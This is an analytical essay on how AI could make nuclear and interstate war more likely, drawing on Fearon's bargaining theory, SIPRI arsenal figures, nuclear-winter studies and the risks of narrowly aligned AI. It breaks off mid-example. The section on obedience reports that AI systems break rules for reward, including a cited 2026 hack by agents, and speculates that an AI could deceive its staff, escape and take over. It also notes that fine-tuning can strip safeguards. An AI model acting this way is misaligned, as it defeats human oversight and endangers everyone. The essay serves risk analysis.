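# How AI could cause global catastrophe through nuclear war and other conflict between states

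## Background: how AI could lead to catastrophe through war between states

Artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to a global catastrophe by making war between nuclear-armed states more likely. "Global catastrophe" means harm on the scale of billions of deaths, or the collapse of civilisation in most of the world. In a war between states, presidents, generals and soldiers do the killing, mostly with weapons that already exist, but AI can change what they fear, believe and are able to do. Much of the writing on the dangers of AI concerns a different possibility, in which an AI system itself attacks people.

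### Direct and indirect routes

AI could lead to mass death by two routes. On the direct route, an AI kills or disempowers people itself. On the indirect route, an AI changes what human actors do, and they cause the harm. For example, a government might bomb its rival's computing centres because it fears what the rival will do with the AI inside them, and the rival might retaliate. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein studies the direct route. He treats AI and humanity as the two belligerents and asks what would stop them from reaching a settlement.

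The indirect route gets less public attention. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, says that public discussion of AI and nuclear weapons tends to begin with an algorithm that decides on its own to launch. Governments have found that scenario fairly easy to disavow, though they have made no formal commitment against it. The centre's researchers expect the military effects of AI to come through organisations' training, doctrine and routine. For example, Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that AI-enabled warfare could leave commanders less time to think and give them a machine-generated list of options that leaves out the creative ones. He adds that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement, which is known as automation bias.

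The routes can overlap. If officers build a system that fires missiles whenever certain sensors trip, the officers chose the rule but the machine carried it out, so a launch could fall under either route. A useful first question for any policy proposal, taken from the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), is whether it treats the relevant actor as humans, human–AI systems or AI systems themselves.

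### Alignment, and with whom

We need to know whom the AI serves as well as the route to catastrophe. Alignment is the degree to which an AI reliably does what a given group of people want from it. If you ask a phone assistant for the cheapest train that arrives before noon, and it finds that train rather than a cheaper one that leaves the next day, it is aligned with you on this task.

That definition does not specify who the people are. They are the aligned group, meaning the people whose interests and instructions an AI actually serves, and the group can range from one person to all of humanity. For example, the heating software in a block of flats may appear to serve the tenants, but if the landlord has set it to keep the bills down while the tenants are cold, the aligned group is the landlord.

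A narrowly aligned AI reliably does what a particular group wants, and that group excludes most of humanity. A mild example is a navigation app that sends its drivers down a quiet residential street to save them two minutes. The app does what the drivers want, but the families who live on the street have no say in it.

A misaligned AI pursues goals that nobody intended it to have. For example, a company might train a program to handle complaints and score it by the number of cases it closes. The program could learn to close cases without solving anything, which neither the managers nor the customers wanted. An AI that serves only one group has a separate fault, and fixing misalignment does not help the people outside that group. It may even make the AI more frightening to them, because the AI would then do what the group intends.

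### Why rational states fight

Frightened states can negotiate, and usually do, so fear alone does not explain war. The standard account of why negotiation sometimes fails comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon points out that war destroys things both sides value, so there should always be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting.

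The argument takes a few lines of algebra. Let states A and B dispute something worth 1 to whoever gets all of it. Let *p* be A's chance of winning a war, and let *c*A and *c*B be what the war would cost each side, measured against the value of the prize. A can expect *p* − *c*A from fighting, and B can expect 1 − *p* − *c*B. So any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B leaves both sides better off than war. This interval is the bargaining range, and as long as war costs anything at all, it exists. (The calculation assumes that the sides can divide the prize and that neither enjoys gambling.)

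In Fearon's example, two players can split $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth an average of $30 to each player, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. Explaining any war therefore means explaining why the two sides didn't reach such a split.

Part of the answer is that leaders have private information about their own strength and resolve, and reasons to lie about it. If both players in the $100 game feel certain of victory, each expects to gain $80 by fighting, and no split can satisfy both. Honest statements would clear this up, but a bluffer would say the same things. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg",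 and the German government took little notice.

A state sometimes has to hide the truth about its military strength, even if its rivals would believe it, because revealing it would weaken the state's position. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But to prove this to the Russians, it would have had to show them how it planned to win, which would have made the plan much less effective.

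War can also result from a commitment problem, in which a peaceful bargain fails because one side can't be trusted to keep it later. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers with no sheriff. Both would rather live in peace than shoot it out, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can trust the other's promise not to. Between states, the danger of war depends on how much it helps to strike first. Suppose state A wins with probability *p*f when it attacks and *p*s when it has to defend. If the gap *p*f − *p*s is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war, no peaceful deal can hold, because at least one side will always do better by attacking. A preemptive attack is one that a state launches because it believes its opponent is about to attack.

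Shifting power creates its own commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger will later have reason to reopen today's deal, so it can be rational for a rival to launch a preventive attack, meant to stop that state from becoming stronger. Giving up territory can create the same problem. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland. The Finns refused, largely because they believed he would use the islands to press for more, and a destructive war followed.

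Fearon discusses a third mechanism, disputes over indivisible things, such as a throne. He finds it less convincing because states can usually offer a payment or a concession on another issue.

Fast progress in AI could aggravate the two main causes. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, imagines a period of "takeoff", in which AI automates scientific research, and military technology changes very quickly. States would then have more secrets, and more valuable ones. A state that believed it had a technical lead might be unable to demonstrate it on a small scale without teaching its adversaries how to respond. A state far enough ahead could take effective control of the world, after which nobody could punish it for breaking its promises. A rival that expected this might decide to fight before it happened.

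Fearon acknowledges that his theory has limited power to predict wars. States always keep secrets and have no world government above them, so these conditions alone cannot explain why one crisis ends in war and another does not. Even for 1914, when German leaders plainly feared the growth of Russian power, he doubts that the preventive motive was enough without the bluffing and misreading. Gartzke (1999) goes further in *War Is in the Error Term*, arguing that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is much like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If Gartzke is right, one can say that a race for AI makes war more likely, but nobody will be able to predict which crisis will end in war.

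### Error, self-interested leaders and national pride

Fearon assumes that each state acts as a single rational person, though he does not think this is true. He mentions that leaders can be biased, and that they can enjoy the gains of a war while others suffer the harm. He calls the second problem very important in practice but sets it aside. Cotton-Barratt considers both problems and adds a third factor.

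The first is error. People make more mistakes under stress, and during a takeoff they would have no similar episode to learn from. Leaders might start a war because they wrongly believed they were in one of the situations where war is rational, or because they thought the other side was no longer acting rationally. Cotton-Barratt hopes that moral horror at nuclear war would make leaders err on the side of avoiding it, but he finds this hope "a bit thin to count on".

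Another cause of war is leaders whose interests differ from their country's. Nuclear war would be deeply unpopular with almost any population, and a ruler who needs soldiers, officials and taxpayers has to take some account of their opposition. A dictator who expects AI to do these people's work may feel less restrained. Elected leaders may also feel less restrained if events move so fast that they no longer expect elections to decide their future.

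National pride would rarely start a war on its own, but it shrinks the set of acceptable settlements. Leaders may reject a deal that would be good for every person in their country because it gives some sovereignty to an international body. They may do so out of conviction or for fear of looking unpatriotic.

All of this is one essayist's careful reasoning, and Cotton-Barratt does not claim to have measured any of it. He grants that, from a distance, AI might be as likely to cut the yearly risk of nuclear war tenfold as to raise it tenfold. But he thinks the possible rise matters more, because when the risk is already low, a large cut is merely nice to have, while a large rise could be catastrophic. He is unsure whether war, misaligned AI or permanent totalitarian rule is the biggest danger from AI.

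### Nuclear weapons and deterrence

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The most widely used public count comes from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Its *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Russia and the United States own almost 86 per cent of them. The figures are estimates, and those for Israel and North Korea rest on very little public information.

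| State | Deployed warheads | Usable stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

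"Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces; the rest of the stockpile is in storage and would need some preparation before use. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads are on ballistic missiles kept on high alert, and nearly all of these warheads are Russian or American.

The number of warheads that would survive an attack matters most for peace. A state has second-strike capability if its nuclear forces could survive a first attack and retaliate. States usually rely on submarines for this, because they are very hard to find at sea. About 970 of the deployed American warheads are on submarines. When two states both have second-strike capability, neither can attack the other without risking its own destruction, a situation strategists call mutual assured destruction.

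In Fearon's terms, assured retaliation makes the costs of war greater than the value of everything in dispute. The bargaining range then covers every possible deal, including very bad ones, and striking first gains nothing. Assured retaliation is the best reason to expect nuclear states to keep avoiding all-out war, and AI does not obviously weaken it. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon doubts that even very advanced AI could disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. In the same volume, Karl Mueller warns that leaders act on what they believe. A state that wrongly thought its deterrent was about to fail could still attack.

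Deterrence also has to work quickly. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine close to the coast may take less than half that time. Some states therefore prepare to launch on warning, firing their own missiles before the incoming ones land. To guard against false alarms, Russia and the United States require two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellites and ground radars, to detect an attack before they authorise retaliation. China appears to be building a similar system. The US Department of Defense reports that Chinese satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre in three to four minutes. After detection, confirmation and a briefing, a head of state might have ten minutes to decide. States partly create this deadline themselves, since a country that trusts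 its submarines to survive an attack can wait to see whether the attack is real.

The agreements that used to make all this more predictable have lapsed or weakened. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. It had also required the two states to exchange data about their arsenals, so each now knows less about the other's, and private information is one of Fearon's two causes of war. In May, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without an agreed text for the third time in a row. France has announced that it will build more warheads and stop publishing how many it has. China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other state, although even a thousand Chinese warheads in 2030 would be only about a quarter of either the Russian or the American stockpile today.

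In a brief conflict in May 2025, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Both governments then took steps to avoid escalation, because their leaders could have lost everything. Their restraint is somewhat reassuring, but it might fail if such crises happen repeatedly.

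### How bad a nuclear war could be

Estimates of how many people blast, fire and radiation would kill depend on the number of warheads and, above all, on the targets. In 2019, Princeton University's Program on Science and Global Security simulated a war between Russia and NATO that escalated from the battlefield to cities, and estimated that about 34 million people would die within a few hours. In a 2022 *Nature Food* paper, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues used estimates of about 360 million direct deaths for a much larger American–Russian exchange and 27 million for a small war between India and Pakistan.

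Hunger could kill far more. The hypothesis of nuclear winter runs as follows. Burning cities produce black soot. If the fires are fierce enough, the soot rises into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out, and stays there for years. Less sunlight reaches the ground, temperatures fall and harvests fail, including in countries that took no part in the war. Xia and colleagues fed different quantities of soot into models of climate, crops and fisheries:

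| Scenario | Soot in the stratosphere | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan, 100 warheads of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | about 255 million |
| India–Pakistan, 250 warheads of 100 kilotons | 37 million tonnes | about 2.1 billion |
| United States–Russia, 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | about 5.3 billion |

These numbers depend on the harsh assumptions that international food trade stops and farmers do not switch to hardier crops. The largest scenario also uses more warheads than the 3,566 that Russia and the United States together now have deployed, so the two countries would have to bring weapons out of storage first.

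Critics mostly dispute how much soot would stay in the atmosphere. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from an exchange of 100 small warheads between India and Pakistan. In their model, most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, and the effect on climate was slight. Robock and his colleagues replied that the modelled city contained too little fuel. In 2020 researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that sparse fuel produced little lasting soot, while dense fuel produced a good deal. Evidence from real fires is mixed. Smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells in 1991 stayed low and did not have the wide climatic effects some had predicted, but smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 rose far into the stratosphere as sunlight warmed it.

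The dispute is unresolved, and it affects whether a nuclear war could cause a global catastrophe as defined above. Hundreds of millions of direct deaths would be the worst event in human history but would still fall short of billions. To meet the definition, a nuclear war would have to cause either a serious nuclear winter or a breakdown of trade, power and farming so complete that most of the world would starve even without a nuclear winter. Researchers have modelled the second possibility much less than the first.

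Most analysts think nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction. Even in Xia and colleagues' worst scenario, more than a billion people still have food, and parts of the southern hemisphere, including Australia and New Zealand, do comparatively well. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about one in a thousand. That term covers human extinction and the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects, so it includes a war whose survivors never recover.

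Cotton-Barratt likewise expects that a nuclear war would leave many people alive and most technology intact. But he thinks the surviving powers would be more fearful and hostile than before, with stronger reasons to rush to develop powerful AI and less patience for doing it carefully.

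## An AI that serves one group: who is left out and what they can do

Suppose that engineers build a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and that it reliably does what its owners want. The owners would no longer need to fear their own machine. Everyone else might have more to fear than before. The argument that this could end in catastrophe has four premises:

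1. The AI reliably serves some group, G.
2. This makes G much more powerful relative to everyone else.
3. People outside G expect to lose badly as a result, or cannot rule it out.
4. Some of those people are able to cause a catastrophe.

If all four are true, solving alignment leaves a serious risk in place, and may even add one.

The premises do not show that anyone would start a war, because the threat of nuclear retaliation may still deter the outsiders. But if G used its AI to rule the rest of humanity permanently, that would be an existential catastrophe even without a war.

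### Would the AI obey its owners?

Some people who worry about AI doubt that a superintelligence would serve anyone. They expect a misaligned AI to take over before G could win. An AI may obey while it is weak and stop obeying as its developers give it more computing power. The developers would probably see warning signs, such as clumsy attempts to escape or to deceive the staff. But if they were racing a rival, they would be tempted to patch the visible faults and carry on, telling themselves that the rival would take the same risk. Once the AI was strong enough, it could take over no matter which group had built it.

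Some evidence supports this view. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get reward. It cites reports that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026. It also cites a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

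But the danger from misaligned AI does not cancel the danger from an obedient one. Let *m* be the chance that the first superintelligence is misaligned, *x* the chance of catastrophe if it is, and *y* the chance of catastrophe if it faithfully serves some group. The total risk is *mx* + (1 − *m*)*y*. With the invented figures *m* = 50 per cent, *x* = 40 per cent and *y* = 5 per cent, the total is 22.5 per cent. Perfect alignment would cut this to 5 per cent. That would be an enormous improvement, and all of the remaining risk would come from what humans do to each other. Alignment makes the world more dangerous only if *y* is greater than *x*, which is hard to believe for anyone who expects a misaligned AI to kill everybody. (The formula treats the two dangers as separate, although a race between states could increase both *m* and *y*.)

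Timing also weakens the objection, because a government that thinks its rival is two years away from an obedient superintelligence has to decide what to do before anybody knows whether it will obey. Fear of an aligned AI could therefore cause a war even if alignment was going to fail.

### How much power would the group gain?

In the same survey of 2,778 researchers, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance more than ten times as fast in the five years after AI overtook humans at most tasks. If one state had such an AI and its rivals did not, it might within a few years develop weapons that the others could not understand, let alone match.

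AI researchers have no special knowledge of factories or armies, though. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that a brilliant idea still has to go through procurement and production before it changes anything. A rival's spies might also steal the technology and cut the lead short.

The most extreme possibility is that one actor gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to get its way against all others and keep that position. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, say it is "not at all clear" that AI could provide this. Against a nuclear-armed opponent, the leading state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could bear, and many difficult technical conditions would have to hold at once.

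Nobody has shown that G would gain this much, but the argument does not require it. Patell and Guest think that the risk of extreme preventive action may rise if a state's adversaries merely perceive its AI as a severe enough threat. Adversaries will find that threat hard to judge, because analysts can count planes and missiles but have no comparable way to measure AI capability. Tests of AI systems are imprecise and often misleading. Two governments could look at the same AI programme and reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead.

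### Would outsiders have anything to fight over?

AI might also make everyone so rich that they would have little reason to fight over the proceeds. Suppose it made the world economy a hundred times larger. G could give the outsiders 1 per cent of the new total, which would equal the whole world economy today, and still keep 99 per cent. A war could destroy the machines that produced the wealth. Rendall and colleagues accept that scarcity might largely stop causing conflict.

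This is a good reason to expect peace if the outsiders can count on receiving their 1 per cent. But an invincible G could stop providing it at any time, which is an example of Fearon's commitment problem.

Economic growth also does not create more of some things states fight over, such as Taiwan or the position of strongest state. Above all, a government may fear what Patell and Guest call trampling, in which a state uses a decisive strategic advantage gained from AI to end another state's independence. The trampled state's citizens might end up richer, but its rulers, who decide whether to fight, would lose power. The prospect of abundance therefore gives citizens a stronger reason to want peace than it gives their governments.

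Patell and Guest's model gives a threshold for how much doubt about G's intentions the outsiders should tolerate before going to war. War now would do them harm *c*, and being trampled later would do them a greater harm, *V*. Suppose G has no wish to trample anyone today, but there is a chance *q* that it will change its mind once it can. The expected harm from waiting is then *qV*, so the outsiders should wait only if *q* is no more than *c*/*V*. If being trampled would be five times as bad as war, they should tolerate at most a 20 per cent chance of it. Between nuclear powers, though, war might kill most of the outsiders' population. If that brings *c* close to *V*, they should wait even if they are almost certain that G will turn on them.

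### Five aligned groups compared

Who G leaves out, and what weapons they hold, depends on who G is. The table uses an American company, the United States and NATO as examples. The population shares are approximate, and the warhead totals come from SIPRI's estimates of usable stockpiles in January 2026.

| Aligned group | Share of humanity left out | Nuclear weapons outside the group | What outsiders would fear |
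|---|---|---|---|
| One private person | Practically everyone | All nine arsenals, 9,745 warheads | A personal dictatorship |
| A company | Practically everyone | All nine arsenals, 9,745 warheads | A firm that no government can control, or one that its own government takes over |
| The United States | 96 per cent | Eight arsenals, 6,045 warheads | Conquest, or the end of their independence |
| NATO | 88 per cent | Six arsenals, 5,530 warheads | A bloc that dictates terms to everyone else |
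| All of humanity | Nobody, if the AI really serves everyone | None | That the AI secretly serves somebody in particular |

An AI that served one private person would leave out every nuclear-armed government. Nuclear missiles are poorly suited to stopping one man, but his own government could arrest him if it found out in time. The danger is much greater if he already runs a nuclear-armed state, because he would then control both the AI and the arsenal. Those left out would include his own citizens and generals, as well as the other eight nuclear-armed governments. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it plausible that no human can be trusted with so much power (*Misalignment or misuse?*, 2025).

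When the group is a company, outsiders hold all nine nuclear arsenals at the start. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a Center on Long-Term Risk report, describes an imaginary company called AlphaBrain that secretly develops an aligned superintelligence. AlphaBrain worries that competitors could do the same, so it acts before they can. It dominates the economy, manipulates the public, neutralises the world's armed forces and sets up an authoritarian world government. Nobody retaliates, because the company has disarmed everyone who could. If it failed to disable one country's nuclear-armed submarines, the same plan might end in a nuclear war.

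An AI that serves a state may not serve most of its people. Johnson (2025) writes that if China succeeds in building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches or beats humans at most cognitive tasks), it will bind the resulting models to "Party-state governance". The AI might then serve only the leadership of the Communist Party, leaving out most of China's 1.4 billion people and the rest of the world. Other governments could do something similar. Rendall and colleagues expect states and leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests.

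If an AI serves a company's home state instead of just the company, the group it serves grows by hundreds of millions of people, at least in principle. Rival states could easily find this more frightening, because a software company has no bombers, spy satellites or nuclear submarines. If the American government took over an American company's superintelligence, one organisation would control both the AI and 3,700 usable warheads, and it might have old quarrels with China and Russia. But governments also have embassies, treaties and decades of experience in deterring each other, so a rival might prefer a government it knows to a company that answers to nobody. Its preference would depend on how well the two states got on beforehand.

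An alliance includes more people, but the choice of members matters more than the number. Extending an American AI to all of NATO would raise the share of humanity it served from roughly 4 to 12 per cent. The only other nuclear-armed countries this would include are Britain and France, which have 515 usable warheads between them and were unlikely to attack the United States anyway. Russia and China would still be left out, along with all their nuclear weapons. An alliance may be somewhat less threatening than a single state, because more governments would have to agree before anyone used the AI aggressively. But its members' own citizens could still be worse off. In another of Martin's stories, an alliance founded to protect the world from dangerous AI gradually builds a permanent surveillance state over the people it was meant to defend.

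If the AI served all of humanity, there would be no human outsiders. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung go further and consider an AI that serves all moral patients, meaning all beings whose interests matter morally. Such an AI would disregard nobody's moral claims, so the argument from exclusion would fail. In practice, though, people want incompatible things, and somebody has to operate the AI. A government excluded from operating it would have to trust that the AI was working for its people too.

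The share of humanity that an AI serves is therefore a poor guide to the risk of war. An AI that faithfully served everyone except the Russians would include about 98 per cent of humanity, but the people it left out would have 4,400 usable nuclear warheads. An AI that served only the populations of the nine nuclear-armed states would leave out more than half of humanity, including all of Africa and Latin America, but no outsider would have a nuclear weapon. The second arrangement is much less fair, but probably much less likely to start a nuclear war. A policy that aimed only to prevent war could leave billions of people with no protection.

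### The group that rivals think the AI serves

Governments cannot see directly whom an AI serves, so they have to guess. The best-documented example involves AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go and had no military purpose. Google DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by the American company Alphabet, trained it on games between human experts and then on games against itself. In 2016 AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, and the following year it beat the world champion, Ke Jie, at an event in Wuzhen, China. Lawfare reported that Ke was "shocked" and "deeply impressed".

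Chinese military researchers took a close interest all the same. Xiao's 2025 doctoral dissertation, *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, studied more than 11,000 Chinese military publications from around that time. It used the synthetic control method, which combines unaffected cases into an artificial comparison that tracks the real case before an event, and treats the later gap between the two as the event's effect. By this measure, AlphaGo caused a significant rise in the Chinese military's publications on AI. Xiao calls it a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. He also examined what the publications said and, as Patell and Guest report, found that their writers consistently linked DeepMind's abilities to the power of the American state, as if the firm were an extension of the government.

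A company had built the program, but foreign officers saw a state behind it. The increase in publications is evidence of attention, not of a decision to attack, and the people who write military journals do not command the missile forces. China's government also published a national AI plan in 2017, which may have encouraged some of the articles. Still, if a program that only played Go could draw this much attention, one with obvious military uses would probably draw more.

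The officers also had some grounds for their guess. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, for AI with military uses. Patell and Guest point out that the US government could buy strategically important capabilities from independent companies, or form closer ties with the companies in future. Its adversaries might believe it had done so even if it had not. To judge how far a company's technology belongs to its state, a foreign analyst would want to know how easily the government can give the company orders and how closely civilian and military industry work together. Both are hard to learn from abroad and can change with a new law or a new president.

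Americans have the same difficulty with China. Johnson describes AGI as a top-priority project in the Party's technology planning, with related targets in a State Council plan of August 2025. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they suspect the American technology industry has exaggerated the threat. Both accounts can be right, since a government may want AGI for its economy without planning to dominate the world with it. But Chinese officers have also thought about AGI's military uses. *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* (2026) records that the army's newspaper ran a full-page article on AGI and war in January 2025. An American analyst inclined to see a military programme behind every Chinese AI company could cite that article as evidence.

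Governments could also be wrongly reassured. One might relax because it believes a rival's AI laboratory is an ordinary business, when the laboratory is secretly working for the army. A small ally might assume it belongs to the group an AI serves, and learn in a crisis that it does not. These errors would make war less likely at first, but discovering them could be a severe shock.

For the same reason, a company cannot make itself harmless just by promising to serve humanity. Its staff may be sincere and its AI may benefit everyone, but the promise will not reassure Beijing or Moscow if they believe Washington will seize the system in an emergency. They would also need reassurance about the American government's intentions.

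### What outsiders can do without nuclear weapons

More than 180 states have no nuclear weapons, and neither do companies, rebel movements or terrorist groups. They could use other means of doing harm, and Martin's report is a helpful survey of these. It covers transformative AI, which means AI that changes the world on something like the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and it asks how human decisions about using such AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. It sets aside cases in which the AI acts against its operators. Martin sorts the scenarios into four categories:

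| Category | Example | Severity | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | A race for AGI leads the United States and China into a war with new weapons | High | Moderate |
| Totalitarianism | One state or group gains a large lead in AI and imposes its rule on everyone | Moderate to high | Low |
| Decay | Infrastructure fails, or dangerous weapons spread to small groups | Low to moderate | High |
| Non-anthropocentric disasters | Humans do well, but animals or conscious AIs suffer | Not rated | Not rated |

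Martin concludes that war is the biggest threat overall. Past wars show how much damage war can do, and it is fairly easy to see how particular AI technologies could make it more likely. These ratings are first impressions, and Martin says the report's 1-to-10 scores for individual scenarios reflect intuition rather than rigorous evidence. The report draws on a 2019 survey in which researchers estimated the chances of different AI catastrophes. Their median estimates put about 40 per cent of the probability on war, misuse and "other" scenarios combined, but the median respondent rated their confidence at only 2 out of 7.

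Martin's first two categories differ largely in whether outsiders can fight back. If one group gains a large lead in AI, the result may be war if the others can still retaliate, or totalitarianism if they cannot.

Of the weapons AI might improve, Martin worries most in the near term about biological weapons and cyberattacks. Both depend heavily on knowledge and software, which spread more easily than factories do. Autonomous drones, automated command systems and faster weapons research come next, more than five years away, because armies buy things slowly. New kinds of nuclear weapons and weapons in orbit are even further away.

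Biological weapons are the only non-nuclear means on this list that could plausibly kill billions of people. States have usually shown little interest in them because they are of limited use on the battlefield and an epidemic could spread to the attacker's own population. Martin worries more about small groups that do not care about these drawbacks. AI might help such groups, but the evidence that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung review is mixed. In two early studies, people who planned an attack with a language model's help did no better than people who had only the internet, while assessments that AI companies published in 2025 found the models more useful. Even with a plan, an attacker would still need laboratory skills and equipment. Biological weapons also make a poor deterrent, because a treaty bans them and a state that has them must therefore keep them secret.

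Cyberattacks are easier to carry out and much less deadly. In one of Martin's scenarios, hackers backed by a rogue state attack an enemy's financial system in revenge for an earlier cyberattack. The virus spreads through connected AI systems around the world, and tens of millions of people lose access to their money and to essential services. This would be a terrible crisis, but well short of a global catastrophe unless the failures continued until food ran out. An attack on a nuclear-armed state's communications could be more serious, because it might make the state's leaders think a war had begun.

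An excluded state could also use conventional military force. A large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, and Rendall and colleagues think that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Conventional weapons alone are unlikely to kill billions. The Second World War killed more than 70 million people, about 3 per cent of the world's population, in six years. But a war over Taiwan could bring the United States and China into direct combat, and both have nuclear weapons.

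The claim that some outsiders can cause a catastrophe is well supported for the larger nuclear powers but speculative for almost everyone else. If biological weapons became easier to make, a small group with nothing to lose might be as dangerous as a government and much harder to negotiate with.

### The trade-off between misalignment and misuse

If outsiders have reason to fear an obedient AI, research that makes AI more obedient might seem to do harm as well as good, a possibility that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine. A misaligned AGI might take power from humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal. An aligned AGI would not do this on its own, but its operators could use it to take power from everyone else. They could not carry out a complicated plan of conquest with an AGI that kept pursuing its own goals. So alignment reduces the risk that an AGI itself takes power, but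 seems to increase the risk that its operators use it to do so.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think that this follows from the meaning of "alignment", since an AI might be aligned with everybody. Alignment also comes in degrees. An AI might be aligned enough to leave humanity in charge, yet too unreliable to conquer anyone. But a partly aligned AI might also obey just long enough for someone to cause a catastrophe with it, and still be capable of turning on its owners later.

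They also distinguish between static and dynamic alignment. A statically aligned AI shares its group's goals at one moment, while a dynamically aligned AI continues to follow them as they change. Suppose a government builds an AI to defend its borders, and a new president later decides to expand them. A statically aligned AI would keep defending the old borders, while a dynamically aligned one would help with the expansion. Neighbouring countries would be safer with a statically aligned AI, but its goals would increasingly differ from those of its owners, who might eventually face a misaligned superintelligence.

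The case for a trade-off is stronger in practice than in theory, because the methods developers use today work for almost any goal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more of the kind people prefer. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly, for example to make the model more honest. Either method can also make a model more dishonest, or more loyal to one person. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which introduced a related method, acknowledges that the method could make harmful systems easier to train.

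These methods are also easy to use on a model that somebody else has already aligned. A small amount of further training can cheaply remove the safeguards of current models. An AI built to serve all of humanity might serve a general a month later, if he obtained its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or commanded its developers. Some safety research would help him do this. Many researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct its goals after building it. Corrigibility makes it possible to fix mistakes in the original goals, but it also lets whoever controls the AI give it new goals.

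An AI could instead have the goal of resisting misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that a superhuman AI that pursued this goal consistently would usually succeed. But few customers want an assistant that refuses their instructions, and a government that paid for a military AI would want one even less. Developers might also make the resistance too weak, leaving an AI that is obedient enough to be useful but too easy to redirect toward misuse.

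Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion "necessarily speculative". They base it on a few current methods, which may be obsolete by the time anyone builds AGI, and they do not estimate the size of either risk. That makes it hard to say whether alignment research does more harm than good. In the earlier formula, alignment lowers *m* and may raise *y*. With the figures used there, perfect alignment would leave the world worse off only if it raised *y* from 5 per cent to more than 22.5 per cent.

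Political measures may avoid the dilemma more often than technical ones. A slower race would give developers more time to prevent misalignment and would alarm rival governments less. Independent inspections before an AI goes into use could catch both kinds of problem. Releasing a model's weights to the public would prevent a small group from keeping the AI to itself and would let independent researchers study its faults, but it would also give the same AI to every government and terrorist group that wanted to remove its safeguards.

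## Attacking a rival before it gains a decisive AI lead

If the leaders of a nuclear-armed state believed that a rival would soon control superintelligence, they could try to catch up, steal the technology or negotiate. They could also launch a preventive attack while the two countries were still about equally strong. The case for such an attack rests on the commitment problem. Even if the leaders have no objection to how the rival behaves today, they can't rely on how it will behave once it is much stronger.

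### When waiting is worse than fighting

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) examines how far and how fast power has to shift before it causes a war. A rising state can try to prevent war by making concessions now and promising more later. But its immediate concessions are limited to what it has now, and the declining state can count on later ones only to the extent that it could still win them by fighting. If the shift is large and sudden enough, the declining state expects to gain more by fighting now than by accepting even the most generous offer.

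As an example with invented numbers, suppose two states dispute something worth 1 in each of ten periods, or 10 in total, and whoever wins a war keeps all of it. The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.5. From the second period onwards, its rival will have superintelligence, and that probability will be only 0.05. The declining state would suffer losses worth 1 in a conventional war.

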